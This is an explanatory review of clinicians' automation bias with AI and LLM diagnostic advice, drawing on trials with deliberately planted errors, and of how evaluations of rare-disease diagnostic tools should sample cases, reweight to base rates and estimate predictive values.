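Clinicians accept a lot of wrong advice, even after training in how AI tools fail. The RaDaR trial hinted at this, since physicians who used the tool were confident in about two-thirds of their wrong answers. Other researchers have tested it directly by deliberately showing clinicians wrong advice.

### Accepting, overlooking and rejecting

Automation bias means relying on a tool so heavily that one accepts its errors or overlooks what it leaves out. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research.

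Either form of overreliance could harm the girl with undiagnosed Bardet–Biedl syndrome. If the tool wrongly puts Alström syndrome first, her doctor might accept that diagnosis. If it lists only ordinary obesity and an underactive thyroid, the doctor might not look for anything else. A doctor can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss Bardet–Biedl syndrome as far-fetched when the tool rightly suggests it.

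The review's clearest example of clinicians accepting wrong suggestions is a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
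| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

People also overlook what a tool fails to mark. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), briefly trained students looked for cancers that the experimenter had pasted onto normal mammograms, while a program marked suspicious areas. They missed more cancers when the program marked the wrong place than when it marked the right one, and missed the most when it marked nothing.

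Experts sometimes change few of their answers in response to AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments of whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, and then saw AI advice. They changed their answer to match the advice only 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and giving up a right answer in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the experts must have accepted a larger share of the wrong advice.

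Unfamiliar diseases make all three mistakes harder to avoid. Doctors who know a disease can compare the suggestion with patients they remember, but for a disease they have never seen, they may have little to go on except the tool's explanation. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to AI output as it becomes harder to check, and non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often. Doctors will also find it very hard to notice that a list lacks a disease they have never heard of. In general practice, most suggestions of any particular rare disease are false alarms, so a doctor who dismisses them all will usually be right but will also reject the correct ones.

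How much clinicians rely on a tool seems to depend on who they are and what they are judging. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they trusted these less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind when classifying images.

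### The planted-error trial in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional reference sources.

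Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

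These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the gap was probably even larger among physicians who looked at the advice.

The paper attributes the gap to automation bias, but some of it has another cause. The comparison group had good advice on every case, so even a physician who recognized every planted error would have had less help. On the three altered cases, physicians given good advice chose the right diagnosis about 90% of the time, compared with about 54% for those given bad advice. If physicians without any AI would have been right 75% of the time, bad advice would account for only 21 of the 37 points, and the other 16 would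 come from the help that good advice gave the comparison group. The trial had no group without AI, so the true split is unknown.

A Spanish study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), deals with this problem by recording the tool's suggestions even when physicians could not see them. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases were deliberately difficult. The AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed possible diagnoses in only some of them.

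When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations when it was displayed and 38.8% when it was not. Roughly two-thirds of the matches would have happened anyway, presumably because the same wrong answers are plausible to doctors and likely to be produced by LLMs. Seeing the advice may explain the remaining 17 percentage points, but so could chance (P = 0.09). The assistant still helped overall. Doctors included the right disease in their first three diagnoses in 74.6% of consultations with it, compared with 62.3% without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

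### Missing what one seldom sees

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without an AI assistant. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) showed this in a working hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half showed cancer.

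| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms flagged | 20% | 27% |

Of the 15 cancers that the clinic missed, seven were found by all six radiologists in the test session. The radiologists knew that the session was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings. But laboratory studies that change only prevalence show the same pattern. In one that Kunar describes, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in one in ten, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred.

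*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity did not reliably affect how well people could tell a target from everything else, but it made them demand more evidence before saying one was there. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which suggests that the average effect may be exaggerated.

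Bayes' rule justifies some of this extra caution, but the effect was stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. A doctor who followed up RareAlert's warnings at a base rate of 1% would learn that about eight in nine were false, and might start to ignore them all. But doctors usually get feedback weeks later, if at all. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect when people got feedback only after a whole block of images, although all the data on that came from one publication.

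Unlike some other studies, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

Rarity can also make wrong advice more harmful. Kunar describes experiments by Drew and colleagues in which people searched for a letter T among Ls with a computer's help. The computer's wrong marks did more damage when the T was rare.

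All these experiments involve searching images, which is a different task from diagnosing a patient from their history. Most of the laboratory studies also used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, at least 1,000 times the prevalence of a disease that affects 1 person in 50,000.

No published trial appears to have included deliberate errors in advice about real rare diseases. The closest experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, used an invented one. In it, 175 university students played clinicians and looked for a rare "Lyndsay Syndrome" in made-up tissue samples, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Warning them about possible errors reduced how much of the AI's bias they picked up. But the students could check the advice more easily than a family doctor could check a suggestion of Alström syndrome, because they only had to look at each sample and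 judge which of two colours was more common.

### When accepting advice helps and when it hurts

The same willingness to accept advice can help with rare diseases and do harm with common ones. Let u be the share of cases that a doctor gets right alone, and a the share that the tool gets right. Let r be the share of the tool's correct advice that the doctor accepts, and w the share of its incorrect advice that the doctor accepts.

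**assisted accuracy = a[r + (1 − r)u] + (1 − a)(1 − w)u**

The first term of the formula covers cases in which the tool is right, so the doctor succeeds by accepting its advice or by already having the right answer. The second term covers cases in which the tool is wrong, so the doctor succeeds only by rejecting its advice and having the right answer independently.

The formula assumes that the doctor and the tool each give one diagnosis, and that a doctor who rejects the advice keeps their own. It also assumes that the doctor is equally likely to be right whether the tool is right or wrong, and equally likely to accept advice whether their own diagnosis is right or wrong.

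In this hypothetical example, the doctor accepts 80% of all advice, right or wrong.

| | Rare case | Common case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor alone (u) | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Tool alone (a) | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Doctor with tool (r = w = 0.8) | 0.42 | 0.86 |

A doctor who accepts right and wrong advice equally often ends up with an accuracy between their own and the tool's, here four-fifths of the way towards the tool's. The advice therefore raises the doctor's accuracy if the tool is more accurate than they are, and lowers it if the tool is less accurate. For the rare case, accepting all the advice would raise accuracy further, to 0.50.

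But the doctor doesn't know in advance whether a patient's disease is rare. Among 1,000 patients, 10 of them with rare diseases, this doctor would correctly diagnose about three more of the rare cases with the tool, but 40 fewer of the common ones. The tool would increase the total number of correct diagnoses only if more than one patient in nine had a rare disease. Using it could still be worthwhile if most of the 40 mistakes were harmless and soon corrected.

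Physicians can tell right advice from wrong to some extent, at least in dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an LLM system that cites its sources, and could change their answers. They adopted CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and gave up their own answer 35.4% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong.

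With those rates, the doctor in the example would score 0.37 on rare cases and 0.91 on common ones. The gain on rare cases is smaller, but there is no loss on common ones. The tool can help with common cases only if r is at least 1.6 times w, so a safeguard has to reduce the acceptance of wrong advice proportionally more than the acceptance of right advice.

The study also shows that one of the formula's assumptions is too simple. CORA was wrong on 9% of the questions that physicians had answered correctly and on 20% of those they had got wrong. A tool that fails on the same cases as its users overturns fewer of their right answers than the formula predicts, but it also corrects fewer of their mistakes.

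### Answering before seeing the advice

Answering before seeing a tool's advice should protect a doctor's right answers from the tool's mistakes, and Kunar found that it did. When students had to judge each mammogram before seeing the program's marks, they missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the marks appeared at once, and raised no more false alarms. But the program marked only 60% of the cancers correctly, and on those, answering first raised the students' misses from 6% to 11%. They may have anchored on their first judgement.

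The benefit of answering first seems to disappear when the tool is more reliable. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians the six cases from Goh's trial and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who answered before using the AI scored 82% on average, and those who could use it from the start scored 85%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher. GPT-4 alone did at least as well as either group, so anything that made physicians keep their own answers was likely to lower their scores.

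Answering first also does little directly for patients with rare diseases. In the hypothetical rare case, the doctor's own answer is right only one time in ten, so there is seldom a correct diagnosis to protect. Answering first would mainly help patients with common diseases, whose doctors might otherwise drop a correct diagnosis in favor of the tool's wrong one.

The extra step takes time. In Everett's trial, physicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians who followed the instructions, the difference was about a minute and a half and was significant.

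Doctors who type their own answer into the tool can also influence its diagnoses. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but its list still included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. Lopez and colleagues found the same kind of influence. Doctors can avoid it by writing their answer somewhere the tool can't read it.

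Making the advice optional is not a good substitute. When Kunar's students could choose whether to see the program's marks, they looked at them in only 34% of cases. They raised fewer false alarms than when the marks appeared automatically (17% versus 30%) but missed more cancers (32% versus 26%).

### Showing sources and reasons

*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians often say they distrust LLMs because they can't see the evidence behind a diagnosis. Citations address that complaint, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the CORA study, physicians judged whether each cited passage supported the tool's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

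| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own answer wrong, adopted CORA's right one | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Own answer right, gave it up when CORA was wrong | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

Checking sources worked well when physicians saw that the sources did not support the AI's answer. When a source seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer nearly two-thirds of the time. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question. Doctors are probably less able to notice that this evidence is missing when they are reading about an unfamiliar disease.

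The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The physicians also rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because they had accepted the answer. Since all the physicians saw citations, the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse without them. Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, which was still below CORA's accuracy of about 87.5%.

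Sources take time to read, and the study reduced that time by highlighting the relevant sentences and leaving out questions with more than five cited passages. A doctor who opens a full case report during an appointment would need longer.

The evidence on whether showing the tool's reasoning helps is mixed. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists received GPT-4's advice, including its mistakes, as a single diagnosis, a list of five or a step-by-step explanation. Those given the explanation were the most accurate. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In the blood-disease study, showing reasoning with a list of names had no significant benefit over showing the list alone.

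### Showing uncertainty

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning display in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a two-part nudge, a prompt meant to change behaviour without restricting anyone's choices:

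- A general cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so that physicians would know how often to expect mistakes.
- A cue for each case showed a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Both came from the average rating of three LLMs from different families.

The nudge raised the diagnostic reasoning score by 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the gap in the earlier planted-error trial, but the two trials used different models, and this one had no group that received error-free advice. It therefore can't show how much of the harm from wrong advice the nudge prevented. It also can't show which of the two cues raised the score.

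The traffic light may do worse with rare diseases. The other three models have a good chance of spotting errors that researchers plant. But if ChatGPT misses an obscure disease because the medical literature hardly mentions it, the other models were probably trained on just as little about it and may give the wrong answer a green light. They may also give a red light to a correct diagnosis that only one model produces. The nudge would then encourage the doctor to reject good advice, which is the mistake that matters most in a rare case.

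Its running cost is modest because only three more models assess each recommendation. A display based on the tool's stated confidence would be cheaper, but LLMs tend to express high confidence in nearly everything. Clinicians' confidence is not a reliable guide either. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed autism correctly in 62.5% of cases when an AI tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and their confidence did not track whether the tool was right.

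The easiest option is a general warning that the tool makes mistakes. It helped the students who looked for Lyndsay Syndrome, and *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* also reports a benefit in mammogram searches. But a general warning doesn't indicate which suggestion to doubt. The Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

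### Asking what would rule the disease out

Before accepting a suggestion, a doctor could ask which finding counts most strongly against it. No trial here tested this question on its own, but the planted-error trial suggests that it is not enough. According to the trial's design, in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians had to write down the findings for and against each of their diagnoses. They still lost 14 points. They might have lost more without this step, but the trial can't show this because every physician had to do it.

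Everett's trial offers some indirect support. Its customised GPT-4 criticised both its own diagnoses and the physician's, and physicians using it scored 7 to 10 points higher than with conventional resources. Goh and colleagues found almost no benefit from ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases. The critique may explain part of the difference, but the physicians in Everett's trial also had more experience with LLMs. The tool also left out the joint analysis in 10% of the cases in which the physician answered first.

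With a rare disease, the question can mislead a doctor who doesn't know how often each feature occurs. If 90% of patients have a feature and hardly anyone else does, its absence cuts the odds of the disease about tenfold. The heart defect in Meckel syndrome type 7 occurs in only 29% of patients, so its absence cuts the odds by less than a third. A doctor who treats both absences as proof against the disease will reject some correct suggestions. The question takes only a minute when the answer is already in the record, but it can also lead to another test, with its own costs and false alarms.

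### Specialist review

Specialists resist wrong advice better than other doctors, but not reliably. In Dratsch's study, even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. A specialist who sees the tool's answer first may repeat its mistake.

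Independent review looks more promising. Kunar reports that two people reading the same mammogram separately missed fewer cancers than a single reader, because the pair was less inclined to conclude that nothing was there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a possible alternative, inserting extra images with known targets so that targets would seem less rare, but this did not improve sensitivity over having two readers.

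This would require a second expert for every case, and rare diseases have few experts. A clinic could send them only the cases in which the doctor and the tool disagree. With the hypothetical figures above, either the doctor or the tool, but not both, would be right in 22% of cases of common diseases, so the clinic would still refer more than a fifth of these patients.

That rule could also miss many of the patients who most need a specialist. In 45% of the hypothetical rare cases, both the doctor and the tool are wrong. If both say "viral infection", they agree, so nobody asks for a review. A clinic would need a second trigger that doesn't depend on either opinion, such as symptoms that persist after treatment or a third visit for the same unexplained problem.

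## How should an evaluation sample rare cases before a tool is used?

An evaluation needs enough patients with rare diseases to show what a tool misses, and enough patients without them to show how often it raises false alarms. A random sample contains too few rare cases, so evaluators have to combine several groups of patients and then adjust the results to match the clinic where doctors will use the tool.

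### Why random sampling fails

Suppose evaluators want 100 patients with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. If they pick people at random, they will need about a million, and someone will have to establish whether each one has the disease.

*Development of algorithms for identifying patients with Crohn's disease* describes this problem in Japanese insurance claims. About 1 person in 1,800 in Japan has Crohn's disease, which makes it slightly too common to count as rare in the EU. Even so, the researchers calculated that they would need about 370,000 people whom their rules had not flagged to measure how many patients the rules missed, but they settled on 200. A random 200 people would include 0.1 Crohn's patients on average, which is far too few for that measurement.

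Rare diseases are more common among hospital patients, but few patients share the same one. Eiz AlDin and colleagues sampled 1,000 hospital patients. The 145 with confirmed rare diseases had 120 different ones, so most of these diseases appeared in only one or two patients.

### What small numbers prove

If a tool finds the disease in all 30 patients who have it, its true miss rate could still be about 10%. A tool that misses 10% of patients has a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing none of the 30, so a perfect score only just rules out that rate at the usual 95% level. When a tool misses no one, the upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients.

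| Patients tested, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

When a tool gets some cases wrong, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

**margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

Here p is the share of cases the tool gets right and n is the number of cases. If the tool diagnoses 60 of 100 cases correctly, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many cases.

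In a sample of 100 cases, a 10-point lead is weak evidence that one tool is better than another. Suppose the first tool gets 60 cases right and the second gets 50, with 20 cases that only the first gets right and 10 that only the second gets right. If the tools were equally good, chance would split those 30 cases at least this unevenly about one time in ten.

Even a few cases can be enough to show that a tool is bad. If it misses a disease in all five of the patients who have it, its true miss rate for that disease is almost certainly above 50%.

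### Defining the clinic and the users

Before collecting cases, evaluators should decide where doctors will use the tool, on which patients, and who will enter the information. They could define the patients as "children who have seen a family doctor three times about the same unexplained problem." Defining them as "patients with a suspected rare disease" would not work because it leaves out everyone whose doctor has not thought of one.

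Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, give a good example from research on blood clots in the leg. The researchers chose 1,295 patients by their symptoms, before anyone knew who had a clot. All had seen a family doctor about a painful and swollen or red leg that had lasted no more than 30 days.

People similar to the intended users should enter the test cases, because a geneticist and a hurried family doctor will describe the same child differently. Two of them should enter some of the same cases so that evaluators can see how much the wording changes the answer. The evaluators should fix the software version, the prompt and any alarm cut-off in advance. If they adjust the cut-off after seeing the results, the score will overstate the tool's performance.

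For a tool meant for family doctors, the full test might look like this:

| Group | Illustrative size | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consecutive patients | 4,000 | Base rate and false alarms |
| Added rare cases | 400 | Missed diseases |
| Mimics | 400 | Telling rare diseases from similar common ones |
| Diseases kept out of development | 100 cases of 50 diseases | Response to unfamiliar diseases |

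### Consecutive patients

Evaluators should include every patient who fits the definition, in order of arrival, so that they can't pick the interesting ones. Instead of waiting for new patients, they can run the tool on the first-visit notes of people who came to the clinic three years ago, then use the later records to find out what was wrong with them.

If 40 of the 4,000 patients turn out to have a rare disease, the estimated base rate is 1%, with a plausible range of about 0.7% to 1.4%. The same patients show how many false alarms the tool would raise in an ordinary week. But 40 patients, most of them with different diseases, are too few to show which diseases the tool misses.

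Some patients will still have no diagnosis after three years. If the tool names the right disease for one of them, the evaluators will wrongly count that as a false alarm. To reduce such errors, specialists could review the records of all flagged patients and a random sample of the others, without knowing which patients the tool had flagged.

### Adding rare cases

A region of a million people has about 100 patients with a 1-in-10,000 disease. If a registry or genetics laboratory can identify them, evaluators can add them to the test without examining everyone else in the region. This creates an enriched sample, in which rare cases are deliberately more frequent than in practice. The added patients should be drawn from the same clinics as the patients enrolled consecutively, over a longer period if necessary.

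Taking whichever rare cases are easiest to find would fill the sample with the better-known diseases. Evaluators should instead set quotas for four characteristics:

- **Prevalence:** Tools may differ most on the rarest diseases. On early-stage cases, Chen and colleagues found that RaDaR beat the next-best model by 1.07 percentage points for diseases affecting 1–5 people in 10,000, but by 6.90 points for those affecting about one in a million.
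- **Specialty:** A tool may know a great deal about neurology and little about skin disease.
- **Age:** The same disease can look different in a baby and an adult.
- **Treatability:** Missing a disease does the most harm when early treatment would have helped.

Sampling every combination of characteristics would take too many cases. Four prevalence bands, ten specialties, three age groups and two levels of treatability make 240 combinations, which would require 7,200 cases at 30 each. Setting a separate quota for each characteristic is more practical. For example, a sample of 400 cases could include 100 from each prevalence band and 200 with treatable diseases.

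The number of cases per disease also affects the overall score. RaDaR's developers took at most three cases per disease for their main test set, which covered 3,727 diseases. They report 12,938 cases, more than three per disease, probably because they counted some patients in both the early and late versions. Reese and colleagues had 5,213 cases but only 378 diseases, an average of 14 patients each.

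Suppose a tool finds 70% of patients with the 149 most common rare diseases and 20% of patients with any other. Those 149 diseases account for about four-fifths of patients but only 4% of the 3,585 diseases in the Orphanet prevalence estimate. The tool's average is therefore 60% across patients but 22% across diseases. A fair report would give both averages, because a hospital planning its services would want the one across patients, while the one across diseases better reflects how much of the range of rare diseases the tool can handle.

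### Mimics in both directions

Evaluators should include mimics, which are patients with common diseases that resemble the rare ones in the test. A tool that can tell Bardet–Biedl syndrome from a cold may still confuse it with ordinary obesity. For the girl with Bardet–Biedl syndrome, a good mimic would be a child with ordinary obesity, a squint and short-sightedness.

An evaluation should also include patients whose rare disease looks like a common condition, such as a child with Bardet–Biedl syndrome who so far has only obesity and slightly delayed speech. A tool could do well on this child by suggesting a question about night vision, even if it doesn't rank the syndrome first.

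Comparing each rare case with a similar case of a different condition shows whether the tool uses the findings that distinguish them. For example, two children may both have obesity and a squint, but only one has Bardet–Biedl syndrome. If the tool ranks the syndrome equally high for both, it is probably responding to the features they share.

Evaluators should exclude the mimics when they calculate the everyday false-alarm rate. If a tool flags 20% of mimics but 1% of consecutive patients without a rare disease, using the 20% would make that rate look 20 times as high as it is. Evaluators also need well-supported diagnoses for the mimics, because some patients who closely resemble people with a rare disease will turn out to have it.

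### Keeping some diseases out of development

Developers usually hold back some cases for testing, but not whole diseases. Chen and colleagues, who developed RareLens, randomly assigned 80% of their cases to development and 20% to testing. A disease with several cases would usually appear in both sets, so the test can't show how well the system handles a disease that was absent from the development set.

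To test whether a tool can diagnose diseases it wasn't trained on, developers should exclude all data on some diseases from training, including synthetic cases and written profiles. They should also exclude closely related diseases. If they hold out one form of Bardet–Biedl syndrome but train on the others, the tool will have been trained on almost the same disease.

To test how Exomiser or LIRICAL handles a disease missing from its database, evaluators can delete that disease's profile. An LLM's training data will already cover most diseases, so the closest substitute is to test it on a disease that researchers first described after its training ended.

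For diseases that are not on the tool's list, a good result would be a low probability for every listed disease, a statement that none fits, or a referral to the right specialty. Evaluators should separately count the cases in which the tool confidently names a different disease.

### Reweighting to the clinic's base rate

Suppose evaluators test a tool on 200 rare cases and 400 common ones. It flags 160 of the rare cases and four of the common ones, so 98% of the flagged patients have a rare disease. That percentage, the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on how many rare cases the evaluators chose to include. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* warns against calculating PPV directly from a sample like this.

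The remedy is to apply the same rates to the clinic's own mix of patients, here with a 1% base rate.

| | Test sample | 10,000 clinic patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a rare disease | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Patients without one | 400 | 9,900 |
| Of these, flagged | 4 | 99 |
| PPV | 98% | 45% |

Each false alarm in the sample stands for about 25 in the clinic, while each true alarm stands for only half of one.

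Biesheuvel and colleagues checked this method on their 1,295 patients, 22% of whom had a clot. Among patients with an abnormal blood test, 30% had a clot (the positive predictive value, or PPV). The researchers then drew 100 samples with equal numbers of patients with and without clots. These samples would have given a PPV of about 60% without reweighting, but with reweighting the median PPV was 30%, the same as in the full group.

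The method works only if the evaluators know the base rate. *Clinical features of colorectal cancer before diagnosis* could use the method for symptoms seen in family practice because the researchers had found every case in their population. They also adjusted for the 5.6% of comparison patients who had not consulted a family doctor, since the results were meant for people who consult one.

### Why common cases matter as much as rare ones

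The 45% in the example is very uncertain because it rests on four false alarms. Mercaldo, Zhou and Lau (2005), in *Confidence Intervals for Predictive Values Using Data from a Case Control Study*, developed ways to calculate this uncertainty. One version measures it on the scale of log odds, the logarithm of PPV ÷ (1 − PPV):

**variance = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (sensitivity × rare cases) + specificity ÷ ((1 − specificity) × common cases)**

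In the example, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 99%. The rare cases contribute 0.00125 to the variance and the common cases contribute 0.2475, which is more than 99% of the total. The common cases' contribution is almost exactly 1 divided by the number of false alarms.

| Rare cases | Common cases | False alarms | PPV | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 400 | 4 | 45% | 23% to 68% |
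| 2,000 | 400 | 4 | 45% | 23% to 68% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 40 | 45% | 37% to 53% |

Adding 3,600 common cases narrows the interval by about two-thirds, while adding 1,800 rare cases, which could take years to collect, makes no visible difference.

Steinberg's *Sample Size for Positive and Negative Predictive Value in Diagnostic Research* describes methods for finding the best split between patients with and without a disease. If the evaluators could test only 600 patients and cared only about PPV, the best split by the formula above would be about 29 rare cases and 571 common ones. But the interval would still run from 26% to 65%, and 29 rare cases would be too few to measure how often the tool misses them. The evaluators need a larger sample of common cases as well as the full set of rare ones.

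Formulas like this can make the interval too narrow. Van Zaane, Vergouwe and colleagues (2012) compared six methods on simulated samples in *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities* and preferred the bootstrap. For the bootstrap, a computer repeatedly draws a new sample from the tested patients, allowing repeats, and recalculates the PPV each time. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

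The bootstrap fails if the tool raises no false alarms in the test, because every resample then gives a PPV of 100%. A tool with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.75% could still raise none in 400 patients, and its PPV would be only 52% at a 1% base rate.

These intervals also assume that the base rate is exactly 1%. The PPV in the example would be 29% at a base rate of 0.5% and 62% at 2%, so an evaluation should report PPV at several plausible base rates.

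### Biases in the available cases

Published cases tend to be tidier and more striking than ordinary ones, and fictional cases even more so. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four LLMs on 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.*, and the models diagnosed between 16% and 39% of them correctly. The show's writers chose cases to surprise an audience, although medical educators have used the series to teach students to recognise rare diseases. Evaluations can avoid this problem by using notes that doctors wrote for ordinary patient care, with the irrelevant findings left in.

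Real records have a different bias, because doctors usually order confirmatory tests only for patients they already suspect have the disease. Biesheuvel and colleagues call this good clinical practice but a bad starting point for diagnostic research. Suppose 200 patients have the same rare disease, half with typical symptoms and half with unusual ones, and both doctors and the tool are better at recognising the typical cases.

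| | Typical symptoms | Unusual symptoms | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, found by the tool | 90 | 20 | 110 (55%) |
| Patients whom doctors tested and diagnosed | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Of these, found by the tool | 72 | 2 | 74 (82%) |

Evaluators who relied on the recorded diagnoses would calculate a sensitivity of 82% when the true figure is 55%. They would also count the tool's other 36 correct suggestions as false alarms. For a disease with a cheap test, evaluators could reduce the bias by testing a random sample of patients regardless of what their doctors suspected, perhaps using stored blood. Long follow-up and specialist review can help with other diseases.

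Diagnosis codes miss many rare diseases, so Eiz AlDin and colleagues had a program search the text of patients' notes instead. But medical students checked only the 223 patients it picked out, so the study doesn't measure how many patients the program missed. Evaluators could find missed patients by comparing the results with registries and laboratory lists, and by having someone read a random sample of the remaining notes.

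A patient's record may give away the answer, for example by listing a drug that a doctor chose because they already suspected the disease. Deleting the disease's name from a finished summary can leave such hints in place, so evaluators should use notes with a date and time and cut the record off at the point where a doctor would consult the tool. They could also test the tool with only the patient's medicines and appointments. If it still names many of the right diseases, the full record probably contains too many hints.

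### RarelensBench: rare and common cases from different sources

A tool can also get a good score by recognising where a case came from. This could happen with RarelensBench, the dataset behind RareLens. Chen and colleagues searched PubMed for case reports on every disease in Orphanet and kept at most 100 results per disease, which gave them 267,369 cases. They added 159,334 records from one hospital and 2,400 from emergency patients with abdominal problems.

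DeepSeek-V3 then screened the cases, leaving 157,525. Software labelled 42,836 as involving rare diseases and 114,689 as involving other diseases. The labels matched human judgement in 99.2% of 1,000 checked cases, so they seem to reflect the written diagnoses well.

The paper's text does not break down the rare and common cases by source. The case reports were found by searching for rare diseases, so rare diseases should be much more frequent among them than among the hospital records. Suppose that 77.8% of the rare cases and 6.5% of the common ones were case reports. A program that flagged every case report, using no medical information, would then have a sensitivity of 77.8% and a specificity of 93.5%, the same results the team reports for its screening model, RareAlert.

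Learning to recognise the sources during training can't account for most of RareAlert's result, because GPT-5, which the team did not train on the dataset, did almost as well. It gave a randomly chosen rare case a higher score than a randomly chosen common one 90.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for RareAlert. But a case report may look unusual even to a model without that training, because its author chose a striking patient and emphasised the odd findings. Both models may therefore have had an easier task than they would in a clinic.

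The team could show much of the effect of case source by reporting RareAlert's results separately for each source. The most informative groups would be case reports of common diseases and hospital records of rare ones. If RareAlert still leaves about 93.5% of the first group unflagged and flags about 77.8% of the second, the source of the cases explains little of its performance.

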